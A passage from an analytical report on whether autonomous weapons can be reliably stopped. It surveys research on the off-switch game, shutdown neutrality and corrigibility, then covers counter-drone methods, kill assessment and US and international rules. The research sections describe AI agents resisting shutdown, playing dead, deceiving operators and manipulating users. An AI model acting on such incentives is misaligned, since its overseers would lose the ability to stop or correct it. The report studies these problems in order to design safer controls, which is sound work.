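If the operator errs 20% of the time, the weapon has a reason to bypass the operator once its confidence passes about 89%. At 99% confidence, an error rate of 2% is enough to give it a reason. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine never disables its switch if the person is fully rational, but that if the person makes mistakes, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The last row of the table shows that a weapon with some uncertainty may still have a reason to bypass its operator.

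A poor radio link can have the same effect as a poor operator, depending on what the weapon does when it receives no message. Suppose the weapon is 99% sure that an attack is right and the operator never makes mistakes, but the link loses one message in five. If the weapon attacks unless it receives a stop command, deferring is worth 9.86, which is still better than acting alone. If it needs permission before it attacks, deferring is worth only 7.92, because permission never arrives for a fifth of the good attacks.

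Authority that expires unless the owner renews it is the shutdown arrangement that an enemy can't defeat by jamming. But it is also the one that planning software has the strongest reason to circumvent, so the timer that enforces it should be in hardware that the software can't access.

The weapon may also have information that its operator lacks, such as what its camera shows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which the human and the machine each have private information, and finds that giving either of them more of it can increase or decrease how much the machine defers to the human. An operator therefore can't assume that a better video feed will make a weapon more likely to defer.

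One response is to penalize evading a stop so heavily that no mission could outweigh the penalty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person. According to *The Law of Stop*, the paper concludes that the penalty for evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than the value of any task. Taken literally, this means that even a tiny chance of evading a stop would outweigh the value of any mission, and the weapon might never take off. A very large finite penalty is more practical, but the designer has to choose its size.

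The approach assumes that the machine's goal is to serve its owner's preferences. If a weapon's goal is instead to destroy targets, that goal gives it no reason to treat a stop order as information about what it should do.

### A definition that includes the operator

The off-switch game takes the operator's mistakes as given. Carey and Everitt instead include the operator in their definition of a controllable system. A system has what they call shutdown instructability if it meets three conditions:

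- **Obedience.** It shuts down whenever the person asks, along with any systems it has created.
- **Vigilance.** It ensures that the person asks whenever letting it continue would be worse, on average, than stopping it, given what the person can observe.
- **Caution.** Stopping it does no harm on average.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the person ends up no worse off, on average, than at a neutral starting point. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for a stop and the system obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, which is harmless under the caution condition.

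Each condition rules out a different kind of unsafe weapon. A drone that ignores recalls violates the obedience condition. A drone violates vigilance if it sends false reports that lead its operator to let a bad attack continue. It violates caution if it would fall on a town when stopped, even if it obeys instantly. Without the caution condition, a system could also avoid shutdown by making itself too dangerous or too useful to switch off.

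Carey and Everitt compare this with a system that shuts down when it should but doesn't necessarily follow anyone's instructions. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what it was told. The user gets the right result but has no control over the chatbot, which would disobey even if the user's only wish were for it to obey.

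The definition is hard to meet. It depends on a particular person as well as the machine, so a weapon could meet it with one crew and fail with another. It also requires someone to be watching, so a weapon on an unsupervised engagement can't meet it in any useful way. The hardest part is that vigilance and caution both depend on what the person really values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could specify those values precisely could build a machine to pursue them directly, and would have much less need for a way to stop it.

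### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks which kinds of agent would leave a shutdown button alone, whatever their goals. An agent in his model can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. He proves three results:

1. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause it. This assumes fairly ordinary conditions, such as consistent preferences and thinking at least one step ahead. It also assumes that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button for its own sake.
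2. A useful agent will usually have one preference or the other. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts in runs of the same length, and can rank every pair of outcomes, it can be neutral about at most six of them.
3. A patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now in order to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

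The third result is particularly relevant to a weapon that circles for hours waiting for a target, because such a weapon must be patient to be useful.

Thorstad replies that an agent can prefer to keep running and also prefer to stop when someone asks it to. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, so it may change what the agent expects to happen if it carries on.

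This reply works for agents that give weight to what people want. Thorstad is also arguing about whether AI could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity, which would take far more than a drone ignoring a recall. In a war, a stop order may be an enemy forgery, and a weapon trained to resist forged orders could treat a genuine one as evidence of an attack. A good cryptographic check would remove most of that doubt, but the weapon's goals would still have to give it a reason to obey a genuine order.

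### Making a system neutral about when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Between runs of the same length, the agent still prefers the one with better results. He argues that this is easier to train than good values because the rule doesn't depend on what people want.

His worked example uses an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or spend one paperclip on resisting it:

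| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it compares the average results of allowing and resisting it, while a neutral agent compares the two choices separately for early and late shutdown. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives 0. If it comes late, allowing it gives 3 and resisting gives 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the neutral agent allows it, even though nobody has given it better values.

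*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training agents to accept shutdown. The method gives an agent less reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and Thornley reports that it worked well on simple agents.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he'll be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for it. His mistake is ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers to stay out of jail, and the neutral agent has no such preference about how long it runs. That defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad is right that neutrality can make an agent much less useful when running longer would let it achieve more.

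Neutrality about shutdown could be a serious weakness in a weapon. If being shot down counts as a shutdown, a neutral drone won't use fuel to dodge a missile. The designer would have to make it neutral about its owner's stop but not about enemy fire, which brings back some of the complexity that the proposal was meant to avoid. A neutral drone also won't give up anything to repair a broken stop receiver, so it fails the third of Soares and colleagues' requirements. And Thornley's guarantee covers only cases in which resisting has some downside for the system, while ignoring a radio message may have none.

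In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest giving the system the goal of being shut down, so that it switches itself off if it escapes control. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious, but an armed machine could get itself shut down quickly by threatening someone.

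### After damage or in a new setting

Even if a weapon accepts shutdown in testing, damage or a new setting may change its behaviour. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines when an agent that accepts shutdown will still accept it after a change. The paper describes an agent's surroundings as a set of states, some of which are safe because the agent can't leave once it has entered them, with shutdown as the main example.

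Their first result covers agents that are nearly as good as possible at achieving a known goal. Suppose every agent within a certain margin of the best reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. If the setting changes slightly, every agent within half that margin will still reach one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, as long as it doesn't "play dead". Their second result covers systems such as language models. It limits how fast the chance of shutting down can fall when the inputs differ slightly from those in testing.

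Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but allows the agent to leave. A tiny change to the setting can create such a state, and the guarantee then fails completely. Damage could create one in a weapon. Suppose a stop locks the weapon's release with a latch, and a fragment weakens the spring that holds the latch in place. The weapon looks and behaves as if it has been stopped, until a jolt frees the latch.

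The results are only partly reassuring for a weapon's owner because they apply to small changes, and losing a wing or a camera is a large one. They also allow an agent to resist for a while before shutting down, and a weapon could do its harm in that time by firing its last missile.

For larger changes, Thorstad discusses a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár, which shows that an agent in a suitable new situation will probably avoid shutdown if training leaves behaviour in new situations completely open and every goal that fits the training is equally likely. Thorstad objects that modern systems carry lessons over from similar situations, so the goals aren't equally likely. He is probably right about systems with broad training, but a controller trained only to fly and aim has much less to carry over.

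Damage can also remove a weapon's incentive to defer in the off-switch game by making it overconfident. Suppose a cracked lens causes the recognition software to report 99% confidence that an attack is good when the true chance is still 60%. If the operator errs 20% of the time, the weapon calculates an expected value of 9.7 for attacking and 7.88 for deferring, so it attacks. At the true 60% chance, attacking is worth −2 and deferring is worth 3.2. The weapon stops deferring when it most needs correction, even though its goal and reasoning are unchanged.

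### Orders that a weapon should refuse

A perfectly obedient weapon would obey a criminal. Armies expect soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, so a commander who wants to kill prisoners has to find people willing to do it. A weapon that carries out every properly authorised order removes that obstacle. Refusal could also limit the harm done by an intruder who has stolen the owner's keys. Carey and Everitt accept that users may make harmful requests and that designers must limit users' control in those cases.

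The practical objection is that the software would have to recognise an unlawful order. That may be possible for an attack on a marked hospital at known coordinates, but it is much harder when the software must judge whether the people in a lorry are soldiers. An enemy could also exploit the rule by putting protected symbols on military vehicles.

A weapon can refuse to attack and still accept an order to stop, since it holds fire in both cases. Refusing to do harm can conflict with accepting a stop when stopping would itself cause harm. For example, if the weapon is shooting down rockets aimed at a hospital, people could die if it stops. But software that is allowed to judge stop orders will sometimes misjudge them. If it wrongly refused one genuine stop order in 20, the stop would be at most 95% reliable, while American test ranges require 99.9%.

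The deeper conflict is over who may change the weapon's rules. If a weapon refuses an order, its owner can reprogram it to comply. To prevent this, the weapon would have to resist alteration by its owner, which Soares and colleagues' first requirement rules out. That resistance would also stop the owner from correcting a mistaken rule.

The best compromise is probably to let a weapon refuse orders to attack but never orders to stop, and to prevent its crew from changing the refusal rules. Changing those rules could require keys held by two separate authorities, such as the military command and an independent legal office. The people holding the keys would then resist an unlawful change, so the weapon would not need to. This would restrain a rogue commander, but it would do little against a government that controls both keys.

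## Disabling a hostile machine and confirming that it is disabled

A force threatened by an autonomous weapon doesn't have its command keys, so it can't order it to stop. The force has to deprive the weapon of something it needs, such as a radio link, knowledge of its position, a wing or a working computer, and then judge from outside whether the weapon is disabled. On-board autonomy makes both jobs harder because a weapon that depends less on signals gives the force fewer signals to jam or monitor.

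### Four methods of attack

| Method | What it attacks | What on-board autonomy changes | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the link | The pilot's orders and video | The drone may finish its attack without them | Often none |
| Denying satellite navigation | The drone's estimate of its position | A camera and stored images can replace the satellites | Wandering, perhaps only for a while |
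| Physical interception | The airframe, motors and warhead | The drone may dodge or adapt to partial damage | Wreckage, if someone can reach it |
| Directed energy | The structure or camera (lasers), the electronics (microwaves) | The drone has no pilot to take over if its computer fails | Burning or break-up from a laser, perhaps nothing visible from microwaves |

Jamming works well against a drone that a pilot steers by video all the way to impact. Many Ukrainian drones now have target lock, which lets the pilot mark a target on the screen so that the software keeps steering towards it if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls it very useful because crews often lose the signal shortly before impact, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Jamming can cut the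 signal, but so can a steep dive, which can make the drone's antenna lose its satellite.

Some of the best evidence that target lock works comes from the side under attack. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, in which the drone locks on and continues after losing its signal. But one clip can't show how often the lock fails.

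Russia has also jammed drones earlier in their flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who complained in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets. This made it hard for crews to keep contact with their drones after launch. Jamming does not affect a fibre-optic drone, which trails a cable back to its pilot, or a drone that has no pilot.

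A defender can jam or spoof satellite navigation signals. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's government, its AI-equipped drones can navigate without these signals by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images loaded before the flight. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, Karmin, of the drone maker KrattWorks, says that even a lost drone can recognise a crossroads and correct its position. These claims come from a government at war and a company with a product to sell, but the method is well understood and both sides use it.

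A drone without satellite navigation or a usable camera view has to estimate its position from its own motion, and UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, points out that small errors from wind and turbulence then accumulate. Suppose a drone's error grows by 20 metres for every kilometre it flies. After 20 kilometres it would be 400 metres off, enough to miss a fuel depot but not the town around it. A clear camera view of a crossroads would let it correct most of that error.

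Physical interception doesn't depend on the signals a drone receives. Ukraine's interceptor drones ram a target or explode beside it, and the cheapest cost about $2,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that interceptor kills of Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones, had doubled since the start of 2026. But Ukraine had also fielded more than twice as many interceptors, so his figures don't show that each one had become more effective. Russia was also sending more Shaheds, so the share that got through may have risen or fallen.

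Russia has responded by fitting Shaheds with rear-view cameras, air-to-air missiles and now jammers. If the jammers cut an interceptor off from its crew, the defender needs target lock as much as the attacker does.

There is much less public evidence on directed-energy weapons in this war than on jammers and interceptors, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work. A high-energy laser heats one spot until something burns or breaks, and a weaker beam may only dazzle the camera. A high-power microwave weapon induces currents in a drone's circuits that can corrupt or destroy its computer. Neither weapon requires the drone to be receiving a signal. Dazzling is especially effective against a drone that relies on its camera, instead of satellites and a pilot, to navigate and find its target. Clouds, smoke and dust weaken a laser, and shielding weakens microwaves.

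Lasers and microwave weapons also leave different evidence. When a laser burns through a drone's wing, a camera can record the wing coming off. A microwave weapon may leave the drone looking untouched, whether its computer is permanently disabled or about to restart.

### Who chose the target

A drone that continues its attack after jamming may be using terminal guidance, in which the machine steers the last part of an attack on a target that a person selected. It is an autonomous weapon only if it selects the target itself. News reports often call both kinds of drone "autonomous", but a defender can prevent a terminal-guidance attack by hiding from the pilot or cutting the link early. Neither method works against a drone that selects its own targets, so the defender has to deceive its recognition software or hit the drone.

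The strongest public case of independent selection is a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, sets out why Ukrainian investigators think that nobody was flying it:

- The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
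- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Each contained a small Nvidia computer. Investigators could read the one from the strike because it wasn't encrypted, and they found stored images of the terrain.
- Its code showed what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

The missing antenna and the Nvidia computer are weaker evidence than they look. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone picks its own target, because a drone on a pre-programmed route wouldn't need one either. Nvidia confirmed that it made the computer in the reporters' photographs, but the same product goes to students and start-ups. The code matters most, but the published account of it comes from Ukrainian experts, whose country has an interest in the answer. The reporters saw two other drones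 that had failed to explode, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings are confirmed, the computer is the best evidence yet that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI.

Even if the investigators are entirely right, people made part of the choice. Operators are believed to have sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it looked for something it recognised, probably propane tanks. Whether the drone selected its target independently depends on whether the station was the target or only the place to search. A jammer could not have interrupted the drone in either case, so the distinction makes little difference to someone at the station.

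The evidence for an earlier claim is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, but treats the report as unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, as saying that these drones had no connection to anyone and sent back no video. If so, the people who launched them could not have watched what the drones hit, and any count of the dead must come from another source.

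Accounts of what is in regular use also conflict. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) says in a single sentence that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cuts off their pilots. Zhluktenko says every system now deployed still relies heavily on a person, above all to choose the target. He is better placed than a newsletter to know about Ukrainian drones, although Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. Most likely, terminal guidance is common and independent target selection is still mostly experimental on both sides.

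Sources disagree about how well the guidance works. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, credits AI guidance with largely solving the jamming problem, first for short-range drones in 2025 and then for longer-range ones in 2026. But in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian developer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. A year of progress probably explains some of the difference. However, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* also reports people in the industry saying that the software often needs improvement and that its performance depends on conditions, and manufacturers have no commercial reason to invent these limitations.

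A drone that loses its lock on a target can still endanger people nearby. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worries that a drone sent to fly 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians.

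### Physical damage, functional damage and the mission

Kill assessment means judging whether a machine that has been attacked can still do harm. It follows the same three steps as the Abrams modellers' calculation, from physical damage to functional damage to the effect on the mission, but the defender usually can't inspect the machine.

Suppose a camera shows that an interceptor has torn a piece off an attack drone's left wing. The defender can be fairly sure of this physical damage. Functional damage is harder to establish, because a drone with damage-tolerant control may still fly normally. The effect on the mission is even harder to establish, because the defender may not know the drone's target.

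Jamming may cause a mission kill without physical damage, much as a lost link did to the Reaper in 2009, but the kill may last only as long as the jammer stays on.

The Zaporizhzhia strike shows a more serious problem with counting mission kills. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building, missed its likely target and exploded against the wall. The attack failed in its mission but killed three people. When a one-way attack drone is over a city, the defender should care about whether its warhead can still explode near people, whatever the drone was aiming at.

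### Falling, silence, drifting and stillness

The signs that defenders most naturally read as success all have other explanations.

A falling drone may still be attacking. Rzeczpospolita reports that the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia began to drop sharply towards the petrol station before it hit the building, as a one-way attack drone is meant to do. The defender can learn more from the path of the fall. An unpowered drone follows a path that depends on its speed, its drag and the wind, and the defender can use radar to compare the drone's actual path with the expected one. If the drone keeps bending away from the expected path towards a building, something on board is probably still steering it. The comparison takes time, and a drone at low altitude reaches the ground in seconds.

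Radio silence is a less reliable sign that a drone is disabled than it used to be. When a drone stops sending video, the defender's attack may have destroyed its transmitter or power supply, or its pilot may have handed over to target lock. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that the AI-equipped Molniyas may escape conventional drone detectors, so a defender who relies on radio may hear nothing from a drone that works perfectly.

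Drifting suggests that a drone can no longer determine its position or steer. The loss could be permanent, or the drone could be flying on an estimate of its position until its camera finds a landmark. Karmin describes drones that fly on through a jammed area until they can receive satellite signals again. A defender who stops watching at the edge of the jammer's range would miss the recovery.

Stillness is the most dangerous sign to trust, because people are more likely to approach a drone that isn't moving. Some of the Molniyas failed to explode and stayed largely intact. From a distance, nobody could tell whether a warhead was a dud, had never armed, or had armed and not yet gone off. A fuze may have its own small battery or a spring, so it may still work when the drone's motors are dead and its main battery is flat. It may also not need an order to set off the warhead. According to UNIAN,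 Ukraine said after its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases that the warheads of some drones had activated automatically when the drones detected their targets.

A machine may also be still because it is waiting. A drone that lands beside a road saves its battery and can take off when a lorry passes. A ground robot can stop and keep its gun pointed at a door. Armies treat unexploded shells as live until a specialist has made them safe, and a motionless autonomous weapon warrants at least the same caution, since it may be able to detect anyone approaching. The defender can inspect it with a robot, or destroy it from a distance if the surroundings allow.

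Wreckage can help defenders prepare for later attacks. From the unencrypted computer, Ukrainian investigators got a list of what the drones attack. They could not have learned this by watching the drones fly. The list can't help against the drone it came from, but defenders can use it to decide what to protect next time and which signs to ignore.

### Whether to shoot again

A defender who has doubtful evidence that a drone is disabled must decide whether another shot is worth firing. In a hypothetical example, an attack has a 70% chance of disabling a drone. The defender then looks for a sign, such as an uncontrolled fall, that appears in 90% of disabled drones and 20% of working ones.

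If the sign appears, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the drone still works:

(0.30 × 0.2) / (0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69 = 0.087

Suppose that a leak, meaning a drone that gets through and does its harm, costs 50 times as much as a shot. A second shot prevents the leak only if the drone still works and the shot disables it, so its value, measured in shots, is

0.087 × 0.7 × 50 = 3.0

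Firing uses one shot and saves three, so the defender should fire. If a second, independent sign appears before the shot, the chance that the drone still works falls to 0.021. Firing would then save only about 0.7 shots, so the defender should hold fire.

| What the defender has seen | Chance the drone still works | Value of another shot | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 10.5 | Fire |
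| Looked for the sign and did not find it | 0.77 | 27 | Fire |
| One sign | 0.087 | 3.0 | Fire |
| Two independent signs | 0.021 | 0.7 | Hold fire |

The balance tips when the chance that the drone still works is 1 in 35, or about 2.9%.

Everything in the last row depends on the word "independent". Suppose the first sign is that the drone stops moving and the second is that it stops transmitting. Among all working drones, each sign appears 20% of the time. But a working drone that has landed to save its battery will probably do both, so among the working drones that have stopped moving, perhaps 60% are also silent. The chance that the drone still works is then

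(0.06 × 0.6) / (0.06 × 0.6 + 0.63 × 0.9) = 0.060

and another shot is worth 2.1 shots, so the defender should fire after all. If the two signs always appeared together, the second would add nothing and the shot would still be worth 3.0.

A very small correlation between the two signs is enough to reverse the decision. The defender should fire once the 20% rises to about 28% among working drones that have already shown the first sign, and nobody is likely to know that figure so precisely in a war. An enemy who learns which signs make the defender hold fire can also program drones to show both. The safest pairs of signs therefore have different causes and come from different sensors, such as a radar track that shows no steering and a thermal camera that shows the motors cooling.

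The outcomes of repeated attacks can also be correlated. Suppose jamming disables 70% of drones because only 70% need their link. A drone that still works after the first attempt doesn't need the link, so jamming it again won't help. It would still be worth firing three interceptors if each had an independent 70% chance of success. After an attack fails, the defender should usually switch methods.

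Waiting for the second sign is also risky. In this example, if waiting were safe, it would save the defender a little under a quarter of a shot on average compared with firing at the first sign. That saving disappears if a working drone has more than about a 10% chance of striking during the wait. A defender should therefore fire if the drone is overhead, but can wait for the second sign if it is crossing empty steppe.

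The ratio of 50 is the most questionable number in the calculation. With interceptors at $2,000, it implies that a drone getting through costs $100,000, which is reasonable for a damaged vehicle but far too low for a crowded petrol station. At a ratio of 5,000, the defender should keep firing until the chance that the drone still works is below 0.03%. That would take five independent signs of this quality, and few defenders will ever have that many. In practice, a defender near a crowd should keep attacking as long as there are shots left and the falling debris would do less harm than the drone.

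Firing can also do harm that the price of a shot doesn't include. The last interceptor is worth far more than $2,000 if another wave is coming, and a missed shot or a broken drone can do damage where it lands. Institutions may record the harm from holding fire more carefully than the harm from firing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told American officials in November 2026 to record delays or denials of requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. His order covers approvals, not individual shots, but a force that records the harm from holding fire should also record the harm from firing, or its estimate of the ratio will drift upwards.

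The 90% and 20% must also be estimated, and the obvious source is past attacks after which someone found the wreck and worked out when the drone stopped functioning. Drones that recovered and flew on leave no wreck where the defender is looking, so a force that learns only from the wrecks it finds will trust its signs of a disabled drone too much.

### Swarms that pass on their tasks

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another. If they can reassign a lost machine's task, disabling one machine no longer protects the target it was heading for.

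Suppose six drones attack a town, two of them have orders to hit its power station, and the defender fires once at each drone with a 70% chance of disabling it. If the orders are fixed, the power station is safe when the defender disables both of those drones, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If the power station is the swarm's most important target and any surviving drone can take over the attack, the defender must disable all six, which happens 12% of the time (0.7⁶). On average, the defender disables as many drones in the second case as in the first, but protects the power station far less often.

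This affects whether the defender should shoot again. Suppose a drone was heading for an empty warehouse, where a leak would do as much harm as losing 10 shots, and has since shown two independent signs of being disabled. If its orders are fixed, the expected benefit of another shot at it is equal to 0.15 shots. If it could instead take over an attack on the power station, where a leak would do as much harm as losing 200 shots, the expected benefit rises to 2.9 shots. The defender should judge the threat from each drone by the most valuable target it could still reach, rather than the one it was approaching.

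The chance that at least one drone still works also grows with the size of the swarm. If each of six drones has shown two independent signs of being disabled, each has only a 2.1% chance of still working, but the chance that at least one of them works is nearly 12%. A drone that can no longer fly may still help the others by reporting where the defenders are, if its camera and radio work.

Jamming is more useful against a swarm that coordinates by radio than against a single autonomous drone, because the swarm's members rely on one another's signals. UNITED24 Media argues that breaking the network between drones isolates each of them and makes a mass attack much less effective. The isolated drones can still be dangerous, because each may carry on with its last orders. If jamming silences one healthy drone, the others may also treat it as lost and send a replacement, so that two drones attack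 one target and none attacks another. Whether that helps the defender depends on which target gets the extra drone.

The public evidence for such swarms is thin. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described a group of six Russian drones with wings of different colours, apparently so that they could recognise one another by camera. The Institute for the Study of War passed on reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six, and that they chose their own targets. If drones can coordinate by sight, jamming their radios won't necessarily separate them. But none of these reports describes a drone taking over another's task, which is much harder than recognising a neighbour. The drones may recognise one another only to avoid colliding.

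The group of about six drones over Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 wasn't transmitting, so the drones could hardly have shared information about losses by radio. They may have been flying similar routes independently. A defender under attack couldn't have known that, and would have had to assess each one.

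## What the rules require and how a shutdown claim is tested

The Pentagon requires its autonomous weapons to have a means of deactivation, but its main policy sets no figure for how reliably or quickly it must work. Checking a claim that an owner can stop a weapon requires turning the policy into tests. The number of possible tests grows very fast when they must also cover damaged weapons.

### The Pentagon's directive

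Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons and supplies the usual definition of the term. Its 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". A weapon must also complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

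A weapon that has lost its radio link can't get operator input, so it must break off once it exceeds its time or area limit. It may still be able to begin another engagement after that, so breaking off falls short of a stop. Even a clear deactivation procedure doesn't help if the weapon never receives the order.

The directive is stricter about supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to end an engagement even after the weapon has failed. The Department of Defense counts jamming, false signals, coding errors and enemy decoys among the causes of failure.

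The directive sets no numerical minimums for risk and reliability. The Pentagon's head of research oversees work on those thresholds, so the required figure could differ from one weapon to the next.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles don't need this review, but must still meet the design and testing rules. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

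### What changed in 2026

In a memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Human Rights Watch claims in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to apply an appropriate degree of human judgment to any use of force.

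The memo's public text doesn't support that claim. It mentions neither the directive nor human judgment, and in late March the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy. The memo's classified annex could go further.

But the memo may have made the requirement easier to bypass. Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. The directive is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive. It is less clear whether that duty would cover a waiver by the board.

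On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted the judgement of commanders and operators.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes deadlines that officials set on 30 November for a new military command for drones and robots. The reported deadlines cover its commander, robotics careers and purchasing powers, but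 not the directive. An evaluator in December 2026 should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 text.

### The Coons-Reed bill

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have proposed putting similar requirements into law. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would require a means for people to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The wording is close to one of the ethical principles already in the directive. The main advantage of a statute is that a defence secretary could not cancel it by memo.

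The bill has ten exceptions, including mines, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles. Two others matter more for stopping a weapon.

One exemption covers supervised weapons that target objects to intercept sudden or massed attacks. The directive exempts many of these weapons only from the senior review. The bill would also exempt them from the duty to keep a means of deactivation, and probably from its testing rules, which apply only to systems under the bill's main policy.

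The other exception covers a weapon that no operator continuously monitors. The defence secretary would first have to review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would then notify the congressional defence committees, and the exception would apply if none objected within 30 days. The weapon would no longer need a means of deactivation, although a weapon that nobody is watching most needs a built-in stop. A separate ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply.

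According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, new Senate legislation on autonomous weapons and military AI faces an uncertain path through Congress. The House version of the defence policy bill is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of the landmine protocol. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new treaty. Government experts produced a text in September 2026. In November, the convention's review conference extended the work to 2028 but gave the experts no mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Just Security, the United Nations had wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026.

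The United States does not support a ban. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. Russia also opposes a new treaty and says existing international law is enough.

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wants governments to strengthen a draft treaty that would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken a similar position since 2021. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. For the others, it wants limits on where and how long they operate, and enough supervision for people to intervene and deactivate them in time.

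The American directive and the Red Cross agree on several practical points, including limits on time and area and a way to deactivate the weapon. They disagree about bans and about whether a treaty should make the limits binding. Unlike either of them, the landmine protocol gives a reliability figure, which makes it much easier to tell whether a mine complies.

### Command software has no single switch

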